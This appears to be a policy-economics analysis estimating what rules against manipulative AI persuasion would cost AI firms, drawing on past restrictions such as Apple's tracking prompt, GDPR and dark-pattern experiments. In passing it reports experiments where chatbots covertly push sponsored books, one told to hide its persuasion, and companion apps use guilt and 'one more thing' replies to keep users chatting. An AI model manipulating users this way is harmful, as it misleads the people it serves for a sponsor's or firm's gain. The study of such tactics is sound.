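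Some of the shops that bought the ads did much worse. Aridor and colleagues had data on about 1,800 online shops and, separately, on about 2,400 advertisers. Clicks on the Meta ads that depended most on outside data fell by 37% relative to other Meta ads. Firms moved about 5 percentage points of their advertising budgets to Google, but those that had relied most on Meta still lost revenue. Most of the loss came from gaining fewer new customers, and smaller firms bore most of it.

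Aridor and colleagues put the fall in firms' revenue at 39.4% in their June 2024 draft. Their published version gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. All these figures compare firms that depended heavily on Meta with firms that depended on it less. If shoppers who no longer saw one shop's ad bought from another, the comparison counts the sale twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. So even the published range is likely to be too high for the industry as a whole.

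Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran experiments inside Meta for *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. Without outside data, the median cost of winning a new customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. This is probably the more useful number for a single firm, because it is a cost per customer and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the experiments couldn't include Meta's later repairs to its system.

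Google clearly benefited. UCLA Anderson Review notes that spending on its ads kept rising as spending on Meta's fell, since Google can follow people across its own search engine, video site and maps without Apple's identifier. Wehner also complained that Apple's rules exempted browsers, which he thought helped search advertising. Large sellers may have gained as well. Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2024) studied all American advertisers on Meta in *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*. They found that these firms spent less on advertising after Apple's prompt, while market concentration rose and so did product prices, which passed part of the cost to shoppers.

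These losses are consistent with the experiments in which personal information added almost nothing to a chatbot's persuasiveness, because advertisers used such information mainly to choose who would see an ad. Finding someone who already wants running shoes is worth a great deal even if the ad's wording stays the same. Advertisers would keep that advantage under a limit on how an assistant argues, but would lose it under a ban on personal profiles, which would hurt small sellers most.

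### The GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, also made tracking people more difficult, but its effects are harder to measure. The economists Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver found in websites' analytics records that page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12% after the law took effect. Part of that drop was not real, because analytics software may fail to record a sale when the visitor refuses cookies. Aridor and colleagues warn of this problem in privacy research generally, and they used two separate sources of data on Apple's prompt partly to reduce it.

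Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% soon after the law took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining use grew.

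Aridor and colleagues consider Apple's prompt a cleaner case than European consent requests. Apple worded one question and could remove any app that didn't ask it, whereas European websites designed their own requests and complied unevenly. An official estimating the cost of an AI rule should expect the same difference, because firms that write their own disclosures will tend to choose versions that cost them little.

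### Revenue that rests on technique alone

None of these cases separates the effect of a manipulative design from the effects of the medium or the data behind it. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, then both at the University of Chicago, did this for dark patterns in a survey of American adults. The researchers told participants they qualified for a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants thought the offer was real until the researchers explained the deception at the end.

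The control group saw a plain choice to accept or decline. The mild design marked acceptance as the recommended option and made people who hesitated pick a reason for refusing. The aggressive design added information screens that people could not skip and a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator. He gave a second set of rates in which people who abandoned the survey count as refusals, since a real customer can leave too.

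| Design | Accepted the plan | Counting drop-outs as refusals | Share of sign-ups due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% | – |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% | 56–58% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% | 70–74% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If 26 people in 100 accept under the mild design and 11 would have accepted anyway, the design accounts for 15 of the 26, or 58%. A firm that had to return to the neutral screen would lose that share of its sign-ups.

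When the researchers used dark patterns, the price made no detectable difference, which suggests that people weren't weighing the offer. Aggressive designs angered participants but mild ones didn't, so mild designs would be safer for a firm worried about its reputation. Similarly, the promise of "one more thing" was the safer choice for companion apps. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design.

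A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hiding the price in small print, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse increased acceptance the most. Claims that many others had signed up and wording that shamed people for refusing increased it moderately. Messages urging people to act now didn't increase it. If these results hold for chatbots, a ban on false urgency would be one of the cheapest limits for honest sellers, and a duty to state the price and drawbacks plainly would cost dishonest sellers a good deal.

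The loss rates overstate what an ordinary business would lose, for two reasons. First, few people wanted the plan, so design tricks had plenty of room to add sales. If 60% of customers would buy under a neutral design, no trick could raise sales by more than two-thirds. Second, nobody in the experiment paid a bill. In a real business, some of the extra subscribers would cancel or demand refunds in the first months.

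### Making it easy to cancel

How many of those subscribers leave depends on how hard it is to leave. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied ten subscription services through payment card records. When a bank replaces a card, the customer has to enter the new number or lose the service, which forces a decision that most people otherwise postpone. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that customers' inattention raises the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, so a service whose customers reconsidered every month would lose between about 12% and two-thirds of its revenue.

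An easy-cancellation rule would cost firms less than that, because it removes obstacles but doesn't remind anyone to cancel. The best-known obstacle is the Prime cancellation process that led to Amazon's settlement. Business Insider reported in 2022 that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point after Amazon lengthened the process. If subscribers cancel at a constant rate over time, removing that obstacle would reduce the revenue from an average subscriber by 14%.

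Firms recover part of the revenue they lose to easier cancellation by attracting more subscribers. In a field experiment at a European newspaper, between a quarter and a third fewer readers took a trial offer if it renewed automatically. People who expect to forget to cancel, or to have trouble cancelling, stay away. A firm would win some of them back if it could credibly promise easy cancellation, and a law that applies to every firm makes that promise credible.

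### Which cases resemble AI persuasion

The loss rates differ too much to average, so it is more useful to match each kind of AI limit with the earlier restriction it most resembles.

| Earlier restriction | Loss to sellers | What they did instead | Closest AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising | None, as it had earned nothing | Carried on as before | A ban on techniques that don't work |
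| Broadcast cigarette ads | Little for the industry as a whole | Print, then gifts and samples | A rule that binds all rivals |
| Cooling-off period | Apparently small | Kept the same pitch | A delay before a purchase is final |
| Do Not Call | Fewer sales lost than numbers | Called the remaining households | A setting that turns off sales talk |
| Quebec children's ads | Up to 13% of fast-food consumption | Packaging and shop displays | Protection for minors |
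| Apple's prompt | About 8.5% of Meta's revenue; 8–40% at exposed shops | Google ads, and targeting with less data | A limit on personal data |
| Dark patterns (experiment) | 56–74% of sign-ups | A neutral design | A ban on manipulative cues |
| Cancellation obstacles | Around 14% per subscriber at Amazon | Discounts and better trial offers | A ban on arguing with people who cancel |

Limits on dark patterns are the closest precedent for the limits on technique that matter most here. In both cases the firm controls the wording, can test it on customers and can compare it with a plain version of the same offer. But an assistant that gives up a manipulative technique, unlike a web page, can still answer the customer's questions and explain the product honestly. Judging by the petition study, an assistant limited to plain information might lose about a third of its effect, a much smaller loss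 than the figures for dark patterns, though signing a petition is free, unlike buying a product.

The cigarette advertising ban is the best evidence on competition. It shows that a market can stop doing something expensive without losing sales, because smokers kept buying from one company or another. It is the worst evidence on adaptation, because cigarette makers needed five years to rebuild their spending in other media, while a company that tunes a chatbot on live conversations could find a permitted substitute in weeks. That would lower the company's losses but also weaken the protection for users. The comparison doesn't fit companion apps at all, because a user who logs off at bedtime may go to sleep instead of switching to a rival.

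## Estimating the cost for AI firms

The loss rates from earlier restrictions apply only to the sales that a restriction touches, which for an AI company may be a small part of its income. If a firm tells an official that a limit would cost it billions, the official needs to know which line of business the firm means, how much that business depends on the technique, and what the firm would do without it. One formula combines the answers:

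loss = R × s × f × (1 − r)

| Term | What it measures | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R | A year's revenue from the affected line of business | Published accounts, or press reports for private companies |
| s | The share of that revenue earned in conversations or ads that use the technique | A sample of the firm's logs, or an outside audit |
| f | The fall in conversions in those conversations or ads when the firm drops the technique | A randomised comparison with a plain version |
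| r | The share of the lost revenue that the firm wins back by permitted methods | Later sales records, or the history of similar limits |

As an invented example, suppose a retailer's sales assistant brings in $200 million a year, 40% of it from conversations that use false urgency. Without the false urgency, the assistant sells to 10% fewer of those customers, but honest offers recover half of the lost revenue. A rule against false urgency would then cost 200 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $4 million a year, or 2% of the assistant's revenue.

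A firm can easily make the same adjustment twice. The share s covers all sales in the affected conversations, including those that would have happened anyway, and f is the part of those sales that the technique caused. If a firm includes only the sales caused by the technique in s, it has already made the adjustment that f is meant to make. Similarly, if the plain version in the test already argues honestly for the product, f already accounts for the sales that honest argument keeps, so the recovery term r should cover only further measures, such as lower prices or a new ad format.

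The estimate also depends on whose loss the official wants to measure. An estimate for the whole industry should count sales that one firm loses to another as recovered.

Outsiders can often find R, but usually only the firm knows s and f. An official can reasonably ask to see results from the firm's experiments before giving much weight to a claim of large losses.

### Advertising revenue

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, advertising brought in about $50 billion of its $51 billion in revenue. Since then, the number of ads shown has risen by 10% and the average price per ad by 14%, which implies about $63 billion of advertising revenue in the 2026 quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $82.0 billion from advertising in the same quarter, up 10.6%, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en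 el tercer trimestre* (2026).

These totals are far too large to use as R for a limit on chatbots, because they cover every ad on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search and YouTube. But AI affects more of this revenue each year. Meta says its AI investments already bring in substantial extra advertising revenue, partly through "stronger engagement". Google, however, earns less from AI-powered searches than from traditional ones, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026), and is spreading ads more widely across its AI products to close the gap.

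OpenAI's ad business is tiny by comparison. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the rate had reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion less than a month before. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that she also said this was a single day and that she didn't want to "oversell it". A Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), gives the $3 billion without that caveat. The busiest day of online shopping is a poor guide to a whole year, so $2 billion is the safer figure.

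*OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade. If the run rate rose evenly between the company's announcements, ads will earn somewhat under $1 billion this year. The longer forecast is more doubtful. *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, published by The Straits Times in February, reports that HSBC analysts expected AI assistants to take at most 2% of online advertising by 2030. For both forecasts to be right, the online ad market would have to reach $5 trillion, more than eight times what Meta and Alphabet together now earn from ads in a year. A firm that uses its own target as R may therefore count losses of money it would never have earned.

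| Revenue | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising, third quarter of 2026 | About $63 billion | Estimate from company results |
| Alphabet, advertising, third quarter of 2026 | $82.0 billion | Company results |
| ChatGPT ads, August 2026 | $1 billion a year | Company statement |
| ChatGPT ads, November 2026 | $2 billion a year | Company statement |
| ChatGPT ads, Cyber Monday 2026 | $3 billion a year | Company statement, from one day |
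| ChatGPT ads, all of 2026 | $2.5 billion | Forecast to investors, from the press |
| ChatGPT ads, end of the decade | $100 billion | Forecast to investors, from the press |

OpenAI reached these figures with ads that it keeps separate from ChatGPT's answers, so they already reflect one important limit. Advertisers disagree about how well such ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about seeing no results days before the August announcement. OpenAI responded with the example of an online retailer that had earned three times its ad spending, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, but a single retailer chosen by the company is weak evidence of the average return.

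If ads kept separate from the conversation disappoint, advertisers will want something closer to it. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. An agent speaking for an advertiser could use every technique a salesperson uses, so a limit on persuasion techniques would matter much more for these agents than for a labelled ad under an answer.

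### Revenue from coding and other work

*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), citing The Information and Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources put its annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. That is more than four times the quarter's revenue because it projects the latest usage over a year. Ads supply $2 billion of the $50 billion, about 4%.

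Anthropic, which carries no ads, reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, about 34 times what ChatGPT's ads earn in three months at the November rate. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of its models, and its early focus on coding won many of them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. The two companies' totals therefore aren't strictly comparable, but this doesn't affect the comparison with ads.

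The gap also appears in revenue per user. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so $2 billion of ads comes to less than $2 per user per year. Office workers who use Anthropic's enterprise product for work other than coding bring in an average of just under $75 a month each, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). One such worker brings in as much revenue as about 500 ChatGPT users do at the present ad rate. Meta earns about $70 a year from each person who uses its apps daily, so OpenAI may think it has a lot of room to grow.

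A limit on manipulative persuasion would not affect an AI developer's revenue from coding. It would affect the developer's business customers more than the developer, because some of them use its models to sell. A developer that charges by the amount of text processed earns about the same from an honest sales pitch as from a manipulative one, so most of the loss would fall on the customer.

The developer could still lose customers over the rule, and it can estimate how much they pay. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Many of these customers were probably AI labs training their own models on Claude's answers, so the figure doesn't measure revenue from manipulative selling.

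OpenAI's revenue mix is less settled. It earned about 60% of its revenue from consumers in March, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that business customers supply most of it. He has also told staff that revenue has replaced the number of weekly users as the company's main measure of success. In his memo, reported in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI will keep the free version and expects advertising to help pay for it. Most of OpenAI's more than one billion users don't pay, so the focus on revenue means earning more from each of them.

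### Companion apps and sales agents

Companion apps earn little compared with either business. The analytics firm Appfigures forecast in August 2025 that they would take in just over $120 million in the app stores that year, with the top tenth of apps earning nearly 90% of that. The forecast leaves out subscriptions bought on the web. The chief executive of Character Technologies, which sells subscriptions and also shows ads, told CNBC that the company expected to end 2025 with revenue of about $50 million a year. Both figures are a year old, and neither includes revenue from people who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a friend.

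For AI sales agents, R could be the fees earned by the software company that provides the agent or the sales earned by the shop that uses it, and these amounts differ greatly. Sierra, an American company whose agents handle customer service and sales for other businesses, said in November 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Some businesses pay Sierra by result, and it has listed saved cancellations and upsells among the results it can charge for. If a rule stopped agents from pressing customers who want to cancel, a provider paid this way would lose the fee for each customer who left as a result.

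Amazon told investors in October 2025 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. It also said that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to buy. Many of them probably asked Rufus for help because they already meant to buy something, which would explain part of the difference. Amazon also didn't say how much of the added sales came from persuasion rather than from helping people find things.

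### What a shopping experiment implies

The best available number for f comes from Salvi and colleagues. In their experiment, participants chose an e-book using a chatbot or a search page, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When the chatbot actively promoted those titles, 61.2% of participants chose one. When it only listed them first and described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. On an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% did.

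A rule that banned active persuasion but allowed placement would cut sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points, or about 56%. After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, and none of the differences between versions were statistically significant.

The table applies these results to 1,000 shoppers, assuming that 35% keep their book under either version and that they keep sponsored and other books equally often. Each book costs $7.40, the catalogue average. The seller's margin of 30% and the sponsor's fee of 10% of the price are invented.

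| Per 1,000 shoppers | Active persuasion | Placement only |
|---|---|---|
| Books sold | 350 | 350 |
| Sponsored books sold | 214 | 94 |
| Seller's margin on all books | $777 | $777 |
| Fees from sponsors | $159 | $69 |
| Seller's total income | $936 | $846 |

Sponsors lose 120 sales and the publishers of other books gain them. The seller loses 56% of its sponsorship fees but only about a tenth of its total income, because it earns its margin whichever book people buy. A platform that sold no books and earned all its income from sponsorship would lose 56% of that income.

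Sponsors might cut their spending even further. About 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so persuasion added 41.2 percentage points and placement only 6.8. If sponsors paid only for these additional choices, switching from persuasion to placement would cut their payments by 83%.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on total sales. Everyone had to pick a book before deciding whether to keep it, so the experiment couldn't test whether the chatbot turns browsers into buyers. The share of people who kept their book varied by 8.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups, more than a quarter of the lowest share. The researchers sized the groups to detect a difference of about 10 points in sponsored choices, so they could easily have missed real differences in sales. Participants were also giving up $1 rather than spending their own money.

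The result may not carry over to other products either. Someone who wants a novel will usually buy some novel, so persuasion mostly moves the sale from one title to another. Few people plan to buy an extended warranty, and a seller who gave up pressure might lose the sale altogether, as happened with the identity theft plan in the dark patterns experiment. Salvi and colleagues also chose the sponsored books at random, and they expect that an advertiser who matched books to readers could get stronger effects.

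A weaker rule that required only labels and a warning would cost sponsors less and achieve less. With labels on the sponsored books and a warning in advance, 55.5% of participants still chose one. A chatbot told to hide its persuasion wrote less one-sidedly, and 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book. A firm could therefore keep some of its gain under a ban by persuading more discreetly, though it would be breaking the rule.

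The fall would also depend on which techniques the rule covered. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions. The chatbot rarely made up claims. So a ban on false claims would barely reduce the chatbot's effect on choices in this study, while a duty to describe all products alike would probably remove most of it.

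### What happened when firms restricted AI products

No company seems to have published a full account of how such a restriction affected its revenue, but three cases allow a rough check of the formula.

Character Technologies ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, when it said minors made up less than 10% of its users. With revenue of $50 million a year, losing all revenue from minors would cost the company at most about $5 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, because teenagers are less likely to pay for subscriptions and the company offered them other features, such as interactive stories. But it could be higher, because some teenagers had presumably given a false age and an age check can drive away adults who don't want to prove how old they are.

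Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 was a different kind of restriction because it took away part of what subscribers were paying for. Reuters reported that about 250,000 of the app's 2 million users paid, and an annual plan cost $69.99, so subscriptions can't have brought in much more than $17 million a year. Users complained, and some said they had cancelled. In March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February. It never said how much revenue it lost, but the quick reversal suggests that the loss or the anger was more than it would accept. A rule against pleading with users who say goodbye would remove much less of the product.

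In China, some firms withdrew human-like agents in 2026, around the time the national rules on such services took effect. Those rules don't ban companions for adults, so the firms gave up more than the law required. For a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, dropping a minor feature can be cheaper than working out how to comply. The formula misses this response because it assumes that the firm keeps the product on sale. When a firm withdraws the product, s and f both become 100% and the firm loses all of R. Officials who want to avoid such withdrawals should say clearly which conduct is allowed, especially for products that earn too little to justify a legal team.

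### How much a firm gains from trust

A firm that gives up manipulation may keep customers who would otherwise have left in anger. Salvi and colleagues measured something close to this by telling participants at the end of the experiment which books were sponsored and letting them reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points where the chatbot had used persuasion, by 3.2 points where it had only placed sponsored books first, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page.

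In the bookshop example, a loss of 5 points reduces the seller's income from persuasion from $936 to about $802 per 1,000 shoppers. If placement caused no such regret, persuasion would stay profitable until two-thirds of shoppers found out about it. In the experiment, 22% of those who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. A seller that expects no repeat customers would earn more by manipulating them.

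Persuasion can lose money if it drives away repeat customers. Suppose the average customer buys once a month and 5% of customers leave each month. Persuasion brings in about 10.5% more per purchase, so it is profitable only while fewer than about 5.5% of customers leave each month. If one in forty of the shoppers who noticed the bias never came back, the extra income would be gone. Trust is therefore worth a lot to a shop that sells groceries or books, but very little to one that sells each customer a single loan or holiday.

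Legal costs can be much larger. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. That is about 7% of Meta's annual revenue at its current rate, and the part charged to the third quarter reduced that quarter's operating income by 43%. A firm weighing the cost of an honest design should also include some chance that a less honest one would lead to a bill like this. But Meta earned money from the disputed products for many years before it had to pay, so the threat may have been a weak deterrent.

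Evidence that users reward restraint is weaker. In February, according to The Straits Times, an analyst at the data firm Emarketer said AI companies were worried that ads would scare users away. ChatGPT grew from more than 1 billion weekly users in August to more than 1.2 billion by December, while its ads were spreading to 89 countries. Ads may have slowed that growth, but they didn't stop it. Anthropic's success without ads doesn't settle whether users reward restraint, because businesses chose it largely for coding.

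### Low and high cases

The estimates below apply one rule to three kinds of business. Under this rule, a firm may not use manipulative cues, obstruct people who want to leave, or let payment bias a chatbot's advice. It may still show labelled ads, recommend products honestly and measure its sales. The first two cases assume a business the size of OpenAI's, and the third assumes one the size of Character Technologies'. They don't imply that either company uses these techniques.

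| Business | R | s | f | r | Loss a year | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in a chatbot, low | $2 billion | 5% | 56% | 50% | $28 million | 1.4% |
| Advertising in a chatbot, high | $2 billion | 50% | 56% | 25% | $420 million | 21% |
| Subscription assistant, low | $20 billion | 10% | 14% | 50% | $140 million | 0.7% |
| Subscription assistant, high | $20 billion | 100% | 14% | 25% | $2.1 billion | 10.5% |
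| Companion app, low | $50 million | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0% | $0.1 million | 0.2% |
| Companion app, high | $50 million | 50% | 58% | 0% | $14.5 million | 29% |

The most uncertain term for advertising is s. While ads stay outside the answers, the rule would cover only experiments such as sponsored agents, and 5% is a guess at their share of revenue. In the high case, half of the revenue comes from agents that talk people into buying. The 56% fall comes from the shopping experiment. If sponsors paid only for additional sales, the 83% figure would apply instead, and the loss in the high case would be about 31%.

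The subscription case assumes $20 billion of consumer subscriptions, a guess based on OpenAI's total revenue and Brockman's remark that businesses now supply most of it. The 14% is the effect that Amazon's longer cancellation process reportedly had on Prime. The low case assumes that a tenth of the revenue comes from subscribers who meet such an obstacle, and the high case assumes that all of it does. In both cases, easy cancellation attracts extra sign-ups that offset part of the loss. The effect could exceed 14%, because a chatbot that argues with each customer individually might retain more of them than Amazon's web pages did.

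For the companion app, the low case covers only manipulative replies to goodbyes. If users say goodbye in 11.5% of conversations and 37.4% of the replies try to keep them there, as De Freitas and colleagues found, a ban would affect about 4.3% of conversations. The average manipulative reply, weighted by how common each tactic was in the audit, kept people chatting about 40 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did, which is 4.4% of a 15-minute chat. If revenue is proportional to chat time, a ban would cost the app about 0.2% of its revenue. Even if users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations and every manipulative reply worked as well as the promise of "one more thing", the app would lose only 0.8% of its chat time.

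The tactic that has drawn the most criticism therefore appears to earn companion firms very little. But the estimate comes from participants with no attachment to the chatbot, and it leaves out any effect on whether people return the next day. The high case covers a much broader rule, which bans the use of guilt and feigned need throughout the conversation. It assumes that half of the firm's revenue comes from users who encounter these tactics, and that the firm loses 58% of that half, based on the share of sign-ups that depended on the mild dark pattern. Both cases assume that the firm recovers none of the lost revenue.

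For a company with several lines of business, the total cost is the sum of the losses as a share of total revenue. The high cases for advertising and subscriptions add up to $2.5 billion, about 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. In November, that revenue was nearly 20%, or about $12 billion, below the company's plan, and the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed most of the gap on the poor reception of a new model. So even in the high cases, limiting persuasion would cost OpenAI less revenue than one poorly received model.

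When a company sells fewer ads, its profit falls by a larger percentage than its revenue, because its costs hardly change. Without the settlement, Meta would have made $22.9 billion of operating income on $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. If its costs had stayed the same, a 1% fall in advertising revenue would have cut that income by nearly 3%. A company like OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the same quarter, would lose more and need more new money from investors.

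The cost also grows with the business. In the high case, it is 21% of ChatGPT's advertising revenue, which is $420 million at the November rate but $21 billion if OpenAI reaches its target for the end of the decade. By then, staff, advertisers and shareholders would depend on the money. A limit on sponsored agents would cost OpenAI least while it is still testing them with a few American advertisers.
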